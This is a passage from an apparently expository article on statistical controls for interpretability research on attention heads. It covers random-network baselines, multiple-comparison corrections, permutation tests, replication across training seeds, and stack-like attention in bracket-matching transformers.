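Measuring accuracy or probability instead of the logit difference can make this problem worse, because of ceiling and floor effects. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, discusses the same problem in experiments with people. Two factors can add together on one scale and seem to interact on another. But if removing a head clearly hurts the model on nested prompts and leaves its scores on sequential prompts unchanged, the head is selective on any scale without a floor or ceiling.

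Matching the two prompt sets on their average logit difference in the intact model, by keeping only the easier nested prompts and the harder sequential ones, biases the result towards selectivity. The intact logit difference is part of the effect, so choosing nested prompts where it is high favours prompts where the head happened to help a lot. Choosing sequential prompts where it is low does the opposite. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the same error with neurons sorted by their activity before a treatment. The quiet ones appeared to become more active afterwards, although the population as a whole had not changed. Measuring difficulty with a different model is safer, as is making the sequential prompts harder by design, for example by adding a distracting bracket.

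### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

The last control repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Bracket depth shows why this is necessary. An untrained head attends to all earlier tokens about equally, so its output is roughly their average. After `([{}]`, that average is 3/5 opening brackets and 2/5 closing brackets, and multiplying the difference of 1/5 by the five tokens gives the correct depth of 1. At any fixed position, a classifier could therefore read the depth from an untrained head.

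Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that such false discoveries are common. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found small regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which most of the main interpretability methods, including probes (classifiers trained on a network's activations), circuit discovery and even some causal tests, produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. In their own example, a probe on an untrained BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance.

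Their remedy is to run the whole method on many randomised networks and use the p-value formula above, with each randomised network as one draw. They tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks each:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer did much better | No layer was significantly better |
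| Parts of speech, BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers were better, by much less |
| Locations of places, Pythia-160M | Even the token embeddings did much better | The final layers were clearly better |

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues point out that much part-of-speech information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test therefore measures what training added to the layers. A researcher who claims that a head has *learned* to compute depth needs this comparison.

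Méloux and colleagues consider this correction a very low standard. They think the deeper problem is that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations. In their simplest example, two units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping either unit alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. To find out that both matter, one has to set A to 1 when the input is 0, then do the same with B. Two attention heads that both find the stack top would create the same ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues advise reporting all the explanations that fit, how uncertain each result is, and which alternatives the tests ruled out.

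The November 2026 version of the paper also answers several opposing views. One is that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improved methods already contain statistical fixes, such as random baselines, added one at a time. Another is that an explanation should be judged by whether it is useful in practice. Méloux and colleagues accept this aim but note that a benchmark of usefulness can also give false positives if it has no baseline. These are good answers, but they don't establish how often published findings would fail the test.

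Some of the supporting evidence also has a milder interpretation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, got similar interpretability scores on trained and untrained models. According to one commenter's summary in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers considered the result valid but thought that the automated scoring explained part of it. If they are right, high scores are too easy to get, and the trained model may still have much richer features.

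An untrained network is a weak control for ablation. It can't close brackets, so removing one of its heads will hardly change the right answer's lead, and removing almost any useful head from a trained model will have a larger effect. A network trained only on sequential strings would be a stricter control. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studied networks that solve physics equations, similarly compared each network with five untrained ones and with others trained on different equations.

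*PhysSAE* also explains why shuffling the labels can be too easy a test. The quantities it studied vary smoothly across space, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, so they all passed. Depth also varies smoothly, because it changes by exactly one at each bracket. A fairer control would use the depths from a different string of the same length as labels.

A result can depend mostly on the choice of baseline. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an automated AI system to test 141 hypotheses about models of gene activity. Of the 111 that fell into the main categories, about 27 were positive against their first baseline, and fewer than 15 remained positive against the strictest one.

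### How many heads pass by chance

The salmon result came from a failure to correct for multiple comparisons, and searching for heads carries the same risk. If no head in GPT-2 small has an effect and the researcher tests all 144 at a threshold of 0.05, about 7 will pass (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 99.9 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 = 0.00035. With 1,000 random draws, no head can pass, however large its effect, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, or about 0.001. Reaching the threshold requires

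$$\frac{1}{B+1}\le\frac{0.05}{144}=\frac{1}{2880}$$

so the researcher needs at least 2,879 draws. Even then, the head has to beat every one of them. With 10,000 draws, it could lose to two and still pass. For the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL, the minimum is 23,999 draws.

More random draws help only if there are enough distinct controls to draw from. GPT-2 small has 143 other heads, so comparing one head with single random heads can never give a valid p-value below 1/144, or about 0.007. Getting a smaller p-value requires another source of draws, such as random rearrangements of the prompts.

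Kadir and Sonntag's study shows how the number of random sets used for comparison can affect a conclusion. They blocked each of their twelve sets of heads from attending to the image, then corrected for the twelve tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on. Two sets passed, with a corrected p-value of 0.048. Both were at least 17 standard deviations above the average of their random sets, but with 250 random sets each, the lowest corrected p-value they could get was 12/251, or 0.048. Five other sets also beat all their random sets, but they had only 20 each. Their lowest possible uncorrected p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, so they could not have passed the correction however large their effects were. The two sets that passed had much larger effects, but the study can't rule out the other five.

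Choosing heads on separate prompts means correcting for far fewer tests. If the researcher shortlists five heads and tests each one on held-out prompts, the significance threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01. Testing the average effect of all five is a single test and needs no correction, but it doesn't establish an effect for any particular head.

Researchers who only need a good shortlist can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected items that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applied this to features and selected 129 at a rate of 10 per cent, which means accepting about 13 false ones. That rate is fine for deciding what to study next, but too lenient for a claim about one particular head.

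### A permutation test on the largest effect

Brain-imaging researchers have to test thousands of locations at once and often use a permutation test on the largest effect. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its largest result exceeds the threshold, so researchers only need to know how large the largest result gets by chance.

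The version in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, which flips signs at random, suits matched prompt pairs well:

1. For each head and each pair, subtract the head's effect on the sequential prompt from its effect on the nested one.
2. Average these differences over the pairs to get each head's selectivity.
3. Choose a random half or so of the pairs and reverse the sign of their differences, using the same pairs for every head.
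4. Recompute every head's selectivity and record the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times, then compare each head's real selectivity with the recorded maxima, using the same p-value formula.

If a head isn't selective, its differences should be positive about as often as negative, so flipping them changes nothing important. Here are made-up differences for three heads and four pairs:

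| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Selectivity | After flipping pairs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Head B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Head C | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

After this flip, the largest value is 1.0, from head C, and the researcher records it. Four pairs allow 16 combinations of signs, and only the original one gives a maximum of 3.0 or more, so head A's corrected p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. A hundred pairs allow far more combinations than the test needs.

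Taking the maximum already accounts for the number of heads searched, so the threshold stays at 0.05 and 1,000 flips are enough. The test also allows for heads that behave alike. If all 144 heads were copies of one another, the recorded maxima would be the same as for a single test, while Bonferroni would still divide the threshold by 144. In practice, researchers first divide each head's average by its standard error. Otherwise, a few heads with very variable effects would produce most of the maxima and hide smaller, steadier effects in other heads.

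This test doesn't control for difficulty. If nested prompts are more sensitive to any disturbance, many heads will have positive differences and pass. We can instead test whether a head is more selective than the others in its layer by subtracting their average difference from its own, for each pair, before flipping the signs.

### The audit of GPT-2 small

In October 2026, Huang published an audit that combines several of these controls. The task was copying, not nesting, so its results aren't evidence about nesting heads. But it illustrates how the conclusion can change as a researcher adds controls.

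Each of the 200 copying prompts had four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. The unrelated task, also with 200 prompts, was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half.

The first problem with the existing program Huang was checking was that it zeroed heads after the output projection instead of before it. Its measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from correct ablation, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. Any later statistics on the original five would have described heads selected by a faulty ablation.

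Accuracy was also unhelpful because the model got 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right and none of the sums. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between wrong and correct ablation | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Heads shared by the two top fives | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
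| Accuracy on arithmetic | 0% | 0% |
| Held-out effect of the chosen heads, in nats | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Task specificity of the chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Task specificity of random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for task specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The held-out effect is the average from removing the five heads one at a time. An effect of 0.412 nats multiplies the right word's probability by 0.66. A probability of 0.44 would fall to 0.29, which may still leave the word as the model's first choice. None of the 1,000 random sets or the 1,000 layer-matched sets had an effect that large, so *p* was 0.001 in both comparisons. The effects of all 144 heads also ranked almost identically on the two halves of the prompts, with a correlation of 0.974. The effect on copying is therefore reliable, at least for prompts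 in this format.

The random sets were drawn from all 144 heads, including the five candidates, which accounted for about half of the 0.029. The other 139 heads averaged about 0.015. Three of the candidates were in the first layer and one was in the second. The other heads in the candidates' layers had larger effects than a typical head, so matching by layer made a difference, but one far too small to explain the result.

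The evidence for task specificity was much less convincing. Removing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by 0.273 nats (0.412 minus 0.139), about two thirds of the effect on copying. The p-value for task specificity was 0.078, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Huang then committed to doing a single larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and reporting it whatever the result. The effect on copying held up, but task specificity fell to 0.056 and its p-value rose to 0.274.

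Huang repeated the original procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, and found that the chosen heads were clearly more important for copying than for arithmetic. It isn't clear why the two models differ. Arithmetic is an awkward comparison because neither model can do it, so a drop in the right answer's log-probability may only mean that the model's predictions have changed. Huang also compared task specificity only with random heads from all layers, and removed heads only by zeroing them. A task the models can do, with layer-matched control heads and mean ablation, would better test whether the GPT-2 heads are specific to copying. For now, the audit supports an effect on copying in both models, but specificity to copying only in DistilGPT2.

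## Repeating the result across prompts, training runs and models

Huang's audit found clear evidence of specificity in DistilGPT2 but not in GPT-2 small, even though the models are closely related and the procedure was the same. A result from one model and one set of prompts may therefore not hold for others. Repeating the test with different prompts, training runs and models shows how far the result extends, and each kind of repetition rules out a different explanation.

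| What changes | What a repeated effect rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with the same template | Luck with particular words | A fixed phrase or position in the template |
| Template | Dependence on one wording | An accident of this training run |
| Training seed | An accident of the initial weights or data order | The model's size, design or training data |
| Checkpoint (a saved stage of training) | A passing stage of training | An accident of this training run |
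| Model size | Something that only small models do | Data and design shared by the whole family |
| Model family | One developer's data and design | Something common to all the models tested |

Researchers who download a finished model usually can't retrain it, so the seeds they report often vary the prompts or the control heads rather than the training run. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) drew random control heads with eight more seeds, and recommends at least five draws when a control effect is large or has an unexpected sign. But more draws can't show whether another training run would produce the same heads.

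Results should also be reported separately for each seed and model. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) tested how well interventions on heads chosen for one type of relation carried over to others. Within a family of relations, the three seeds gave 0.071, 0.276 and 0.259. Averaging them would hide how much weaker the first result is. The study also ran its five main analyses on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B using the same protocol, with a new search for heads in each model.

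### New wording: heads that settle conflicts between facts and context

Two 2025 reproductions of a study that did not concern nesting show how much a claim about heads can change when researchers vary the prompts. In the original study, *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". They reported that a few heads largely determine which answer the model gives. When they multiplied by five the attention from two GPT-2 small heads to the false word, correct answers rose from 4 to about 50 per cent. More attention helped because these heads lower the score of the word they attend to.

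Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B after correcting the data. The prompts were supposed to include only facts that the model predicted correctly, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, so they had to be filtered again. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of correct answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the heads in Llama are less specialised or the method for finding them works poorly there.

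They also changed the opening word, and replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). These are the shares of correct answers in GPT-2 small, counting only prompts where the model gave either the true or the false word:

| Prompt | Heads unchanged | Attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
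| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question helped about as much as changing the heads, although the question prompts were a smaller set. The 94.0 per cent accuracy excludes 1,403 of the 4,329 question prompts, on which the model gave neither word after the intervention. Across all the question prompts, the model was correct on only 64 per cent.

Subject matter also affected the result. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and many of these contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". The intervention produced a majority of correct answers in only three subject categories. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the subject's name contained the true answer in 62.3 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts. With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 was right on 71 per cent of those prompts and on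 23 per cent of the others.

Campregher and colleagues also tested nine combinations of sentence structures. Strengthening the heads increased correct answers in all nine, while changing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect at moderate strengths.

Their most informative test replaced the false statement with a true one. Multiplying the heads' attention by five then reduced GPT-2's correct answers to below 90 per cent, and multiplying it by ten reduced them to below 70 per cent. Strengthening the heads should have done no harm if they suppressed only falsehoods, so they seem to suppress copying in general. In a study of nesting, the matched sequential prompt, like the true statement here, can show that a head has a broader function.

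Averaging over prompts can also hide a head's effect. In Pythia 6.9B, head 5 in layer 24 favoured the word in the prompt when the answer was a place and the recalled fact when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search using that average would miss it. Such a search would also miss a head that responds in opposite ways to relative clauses and "that" clauses.

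The two reproductions are not fully independent, because both teams worked at the University of Amsterdam, shared one author, and adapted the original code.

### Altered stimuli, ablation and new seeds for word-sense heads

In their work on words with two meanings, Rivière and Trott tested attention heads on altered sentences in more than one model. Their candidate heads in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 in layer 3, did poorly, although head 1 still attended to the clue to the word's meaning when "kind of" came between the clue and the word. Several heads in Pythia-410M passed.

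They then set the candidates' query and key matrices to zero and, as a control, did the same to other heads in the same layers. They measured the damage by how much of the variation in human judgements of word meaning the model's vectors could still explain. The vectors of the fully trained Pythia-14M explain about 0.15 of it. Over the course of training, ablating the candidates reduced this share by about 0.03 more than ablating the controls did. Pythia-410M's vectors explain 0.52, and the extra reduction in that model averaged only 0.001 and disappeared in the best-performing layer.

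The heads with the more robust attention patterns therefore had the smaller effect. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so other heads in the larger model may perform the same function. Rivière and Trott ran the ablations only on the original sentences, because they had no human judgements for the altered ones. The heads in Pythia-410M attend to the clue in the altered sentences, but it's unknown whether the model uses those heads there.

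Pythia-14M also comes in nine versions that differ only in their training seed. In all nine, attention to the clue changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the strongest attention to it was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Trott (2025) reports in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that heads that attend to the previous token also appear at similar times across seeds but in different places.

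### Finding the same head in another model

Head 2 in layer 3 of one training run is unlikely to be the counterpart of head 2 in layer 3 of another. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, because the layer adds up the heads' outputs and the order doesn't affect the sum. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small could be in any of 12! orders, about 479 million, without changing the model's predictions. Layers do have a fixed order, but Rivière and Trott found that the same behaviour can develop in neighbouring layers.

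Researchers can match heads across models by behaviour, applying the same score and threshold to every head. For nesting, the score could be a head's attention weight on the correct bracket in the nested or sequential prompts, whichever is lower. If no head in a model reaches the threshold, the failure to replicate is easy to recognise.

Comparing whole attention patterns requires no theory about the head's function. The researcher runs both models on the same text and picks the head in the second model whose pattern is most similar to that of the head in the first. Some head will always be the most similar, even if the match is poor, so the similarity should be compared with the level expected by chance.

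Heads can also be matched by rank, for example by comparing the head with the largest ablation effect in each run. Some head always ranks first, so the size of its effect matters too. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) shows that this size can vary widely, using ten training runs of Pythia-160M. The task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". All ten models were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate, but the best single head carried the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and only 23.6 per cent in another.

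The number of heads needed to carry the answer on at least 90 per cent of prompts also varied:

| Heads needed | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| More than 2 (the smallest set found had 5) | 1 |

A single head does this task in two of the ten runs. For subject-verb agreement, which is closer to nesting, the search found sets of two to four heads.

The result also changed within a single training run. The size of the smallest set of heads found changed in 106 of 161 comparisons between successive checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy. Some of these changes may come from the search, which can miss small sets. But in 33 cases the change was certain, because one head was enough at one checkpoint and no single head was enough at the other.

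### How stable attention patterns are across retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this on a larger scale. They trained 26 kinds of GPT-like model, with 50 runs of each kind for models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 runs for those with 12. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run, and averaged those similarities:

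$$S(h)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),A_j^{(n)}(p)\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, *n* goes through the other runs, *j* goes through the heads in the matching layer, and *P* is a set of prompts. $A_h(p)$ is head *h*'s full table of attention weights on prompt *p*. The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have no attended positions in common. If a head's best matches in two other runs had similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, its stability would be 0.8.

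Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, especially those with 8 or 12 layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly, but the pattern stayed the same.

Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable, and stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) separately from the gradient update, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in models without feed-forward layers. AdamW barely changed how well the models predicted text.

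Part of the prompt-length effect may come from the measure itself. Suppose one head attends evenly to all available tokens and another always attends to the first. On a prompt of *n* tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n}{n}}$$

The score is 0.68 for 5-token prompts and 0.30 for 50-token prompts, so two quite different heads look fairly similar on short prompts. Longer prompts lower the score of any imperfect match.

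The high scores in early layers are open to a similar doubt. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. The measure also lets several heads match the same head in another run, so good matches are easy to get in a layer with many similar heads. A fairer comparison would subtract each head's similarity to the other heads in its own layer.

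The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which may explain how models with different heads give similar outputs. But Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the scores are not strictly comparable. They report that unstable heads matter more in later layers, but the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

General similarity between two heads could be misleading about whether they handle nesting the same way. Two heads that usually attend to the first token will look almost identical, even if only one of them also attends to the stack top. Heads that both attend to the stack top might also look different because they behave differently on ordinary text. The comparison should therefore use nested prompts and exclude attention to the first token.

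### A bracket head in a molecule-writing model

Jindal and Ju (2026), in *SMolLM*, searched for a bracket head in three training runs of a very small model that writes molecules as text. Parentheses mark branches, so acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`. The model has one layer with four heads and runs that layer in eight successive passes. Jindal and Ju set one head's output to zero in one pass, generated 2,000 molecules, and counted those with unmatched brackets.

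| Ablation | Extra bracket errors, 53,000 parameters | Extra bracket errors, 206,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket head, pass 1 | 10 points | 23 points |
| Bracket head, pass 2 | 5 points | 17 points |
| Bracket head, pass 3 | 2 points | 5 points |
| Any other head, any pass | under 2 points | under 2 points |

These figures are averages over the three runs. In the larger model, one head stood out, and removing it in the first pass did not increase the other two kinds of error, in ring closures and chemical bonds. The bracket head was head 1, 2 or 0, depending on the run. Head numbers are arbitrary, so this counts as a successful replication.

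Jindal and Ju conclude that the smaller model spreads bracket matching across heads, partly because the main head was number 3, 1 and 3 in its three runs. But the number also changed between runs of the larger model. Better evidence comes from one run of the smaller model in which no head added more than 3 points. Since the main head added 10 points on average across the three runs, it must have added about 13 on average in the other two. The smaller model's bracket head therefore seems weaker and less consistent than the larger model's, but there is little evidence that bracket matching is spread across heads in every run.

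In the larger model, the effect isn't due to removing an unusually large signal. The bracket head had the smallest activations of the four heads in the first pass in all three runs, and removing the head with the largest activations did not do more damage than removing the bracket head.

The other control removed the whole first pass. Bracket errors stayed at their usual level, and the share of valid molecules fell by only 0.5 points. Jindal and Ju take this to mean that the first pass is not fragile in general. The result also shows that the model can match brackets without this head in the first pass, probably because the same head runs again in later passes. Removing only the head may do more harm because the rest of the pass then produces output that later passes can't correct.

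These results support an effect on brackets but don't yet establish one on nesting. Counting is enough to balance a single type of parenthesis, and Jindal and Ju didn't compare nested branches with sequential ones.

### Enough training data for the head to form

Small models need little compute to train from scratch, so researchers can use many seeds, but they also have to decide how much data to train on. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a four-layer BERT on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long, with five seeds per dataset size. They scored the best single head by its agreement with annotated grammatical relations.

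This score rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Models trained on too little data began to memorise it before any syntactic head appeared, so longer training didn't help. The four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same dataset size. Results also varied more between seeds near the transition. If only some runs develop a nesting head, the researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with more data before attributing the difference to the seed. Deep nesting is rare in ordinary text, so a nesting head may well need more data than heads for common relations do, although the experiments didn't test this.

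Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified attention model mathematically. With little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its heads could develop distinct attention patterns by fitting random quirks of the training data, and these differences did not help on new data. Varied attention maps are therefore not evidence that the heads have specialised usefully.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

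So many choices of template, score, seed and matching rule give a researcher many chances to find a positive result. Writing down the choices before running the test removes most of this freedom. Pythia-160M is convenient for such a test, because the main model can serve as a pilot and the nine further runs can provide the evidence. A protocol might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | In most runs, one head attends to the stack top, and removing it hurts nested prompts more than matched sequential ones |
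| Prompts | Four templates with 200 pairs each; half of each template for choosing the head, half for testing it |
| Choosing the head | The highest value, in each run, of the lower attention weight on the correct bracket |
| Main score | Selectivity in raw logit difference, using mean ablation, minus the average for other heads in the layer |
| Excluded prompts | Pairs that differ in length after tokenization |
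| Excluded runs | Those where the intact model gets less than 90 per cent of either kind of prompt right |
| Success in one run | Selectivity of at least 0.3 above the layer average, with p below 0.05, and a positive value for every template |
| Failure of the hypothesis | Success in fewer than three quarters of the remaining runs |
| Inconclusive result | Fewer than six runs remain |

These numbers are examples, and the pilot should help set them. Prompt exclusions must depend only on the intact model's results, since dropping prompts after seeing the ablation results would bias the score. The protocol should also cover results that only partly fit the hypothesis. For instance, if the model from one training run needs two heads together, the single-head claim fails for that run, and the pair is a new hypothesis to test on other runs.

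Testing ten thousand prompts gives a precise estimate for one model, but doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same effect. If an effect appears in all *N* runs, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit for the share of runs that would show it is $0.05^{1/N}$. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true share as low as 37 per cent, and nine out of nine with 72 per cent. Raising the limit to 90 per cent requires 29 successes out of 29, which is realistic only for small models, such as the 270 that Li and colleagues trained.

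Putting the protocol in a public repository before the test gives it a date that others can check. The researcher should then report the planned analysis whatever it shows, as Huang did when the larger run weakened the case for specificity in GPT-2 small. A researcher who thinks of a better score partway through should still report the planned score's result first and label the new one as exploratory.

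## Stack-like attention in models trained on brackets

Small models trained only on brackets are convenient for testing claims about nesting heads, because researchers can compute the stack top at every position and train many models easily. The claim that these models attend to the stack top began as an observation in 2020. Theorists challenged it in 2023, and another team tested it in 2026 by cutting the attention link.

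### The 2020 report

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer to predict which brackets could legally come next. The training strings had 2 to 50 brackets. Some models saw a start symbol before every string and others didn't, which made a large difference on longer strings with two bracket types:

| Brackets in the string | Strings fully correct, with start symbol | Without |
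|---|---|---|
| 76 to 100 | 93.34% | 14.52% |
| 102 to 126 | 58.82% | 0.006% |

In the second layer of the models with a start symbol, a closing bracket attended almost entirely to the token at the top of the stack, or to the start symbol if no bracket was open. On strings as long as those in training, the attention always passed the researchers' test for compatibility with a stack. On longer strings, compatibility and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or higher.

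This evidence is now mainly of historical interest, because nobody intervened on the heads. It also included a case where the model solved the task without stack-like attention. Without the start symbol, the model got nearly all strings of 40 to 50 brackets right, but its attention was almost never compatible with a stack.

### Why closed pairs must cancel

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues worked out what a two-layer transformer needs in order to predict brackets perfectly. Their argument starts from the fact that inserting closed pairs into a bracket string, however many, doesn't change what the next closing bracket has to be. For example, inserting `{}` into `([]` gives `({}[]`, and the next closing bracket still has to be `)`. Closed pairs must therefore not affect the model's prediction.

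At the last token, the second layer's head adds up a contribution from every earlier token. If β is the number of inserted pairs, the total is

$$v+\beta\,(u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}})$$

Here $u_{\text{open}}$ and $u_{\text{close}}$ are the contributions of the two brackets in a pair, and $v$ is everything else. Each contribution is the token's value vector multiplied by the exponential of its attention score. The softmax denominator is omitted because a normalisation step then rescales the vector to a fixed length, so only its direction matters.

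Suppose each pair leaves a small remainder of (0, 0.1), and $v$ is (1, 0) if the open bracket is round and (−1, 0) if it is square. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| Inserted pairs | Direction if `(` is open | Direction if `[` is open | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| 10 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | (0.01, 1.00) | (−0.01, 1.00) | 0.02 |

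With enough pairs, the remainder swamps the information about which bracket is open. For a model to be right at every input length, $u_{\text{open}}+u_{\text{close}}$ must therefore be zero. The two value vectors must then point in opposite directions, and the attention scores must compensate for any difference in their norms. Those norms don't depend on which closing bracket is attending, so the difference between the two scores can't either.

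This is the balance condition. In the notation used earlier for queries and keys, it is

$$(e_c-e_{c'})\,W_Q W_K^{\top}\,(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}})^{\top}=0$$

The first layer passes the vectors $e$ to the second. The vectors $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ represent a matching pair of brackets of any type and depth, and $e_c$ and $e_{c'}$ represent any two closing brackets that leave another bracket open.

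A closing bracket may attend more to the opening bracket of a pair than to its closing bracket, but the ratio of the two attention weights must be the same for every closing bracket. If one closing bracket gives the pair weights of 0.20 and 0.10, another can give it 0.02 and 0.01, but not 0.02 and 0.02.

### How uniform attention can solve the task

If the second layer's query and key matrices are zero, every attention score is zero and the head attends evenly to all tokens. The balance condition then holds automatically, since both sides of every comparison are equal.

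It may seem odd that such a head could help to find the stack top. It can do so through its values. Suppose each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction in the value vectors. An opening bracket adds 1 in its direction, and its partner subtracts 1. For `([{}]`, the contributions are:

| Token | `(` | `[` | `{` | `}` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | round, depth 1 | square, depth 2 | curly, depth 3 | curly, depth 3 | square, depth 2 |
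| Contribution | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Only "round, depth 1" is left. If several brackets were still open, each would leave its own entry, so the sum would record the whole stack. The feed-forward network after the head can get the current depth from the residual stream and look up the bracket type recorded at that depth.

The first layer can also compute depth with uniform attention, by averaging opening and closing brackets. This requires a start symbol, because a plain average is the same for a string and for that string written twice. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer of this kind can generate strings of any length if their depth is capped. They also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

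An attention map of such a model would show nothing about nesting, even though the head's output would contain the complete stack, because all the relevant structure would be in the output-value circuit.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers only two-layer transformers whose first layer is "minimal", meaning that its output vector for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The model must also minimise squared error at every string length, and no bracket's value vector may become zero when the normalisation step subtracts the mean.

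Under these assumptions, the balance condition is necessary. Wen and colleagues show that it can also be sufficient, using linearly independent first-layer vectors and a feed-forward network with six layers instead of the usual two. They also normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. If the addition comes first, they expect a similar condition to be necessary, but it is no longer sufficient.

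In `()([]`, the first and third tokens are both `(` at depth 1, so the minimal first layer gives them identical vectors. The second layer then gives them identical keys and equal attention weights, so the third token, the only bracket still open, can get at most half of the attention. A head can't single out the stack top on strings like this unless the first layer also passes on some positional information. The theorem therefore shows that other solutions exist, but it doesn't describe models that use position to find the stack top.

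Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the remainder from each closed pair must shrink in proportion to 1/*N* for strings of length *N*. But the loss it requires shrinks exponentially with length. For the bracket language in their experiments, the shortest strings it covers have 33 tokens, and the average loss would have to be below 10⁻³⁹. No real training run will reach that loss, so balance in a trained model has to be measured because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

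### How often stack-like attention appeared

Training could nearly always find the same solution even if many exist. Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of brackets. The strings had two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 tokens. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

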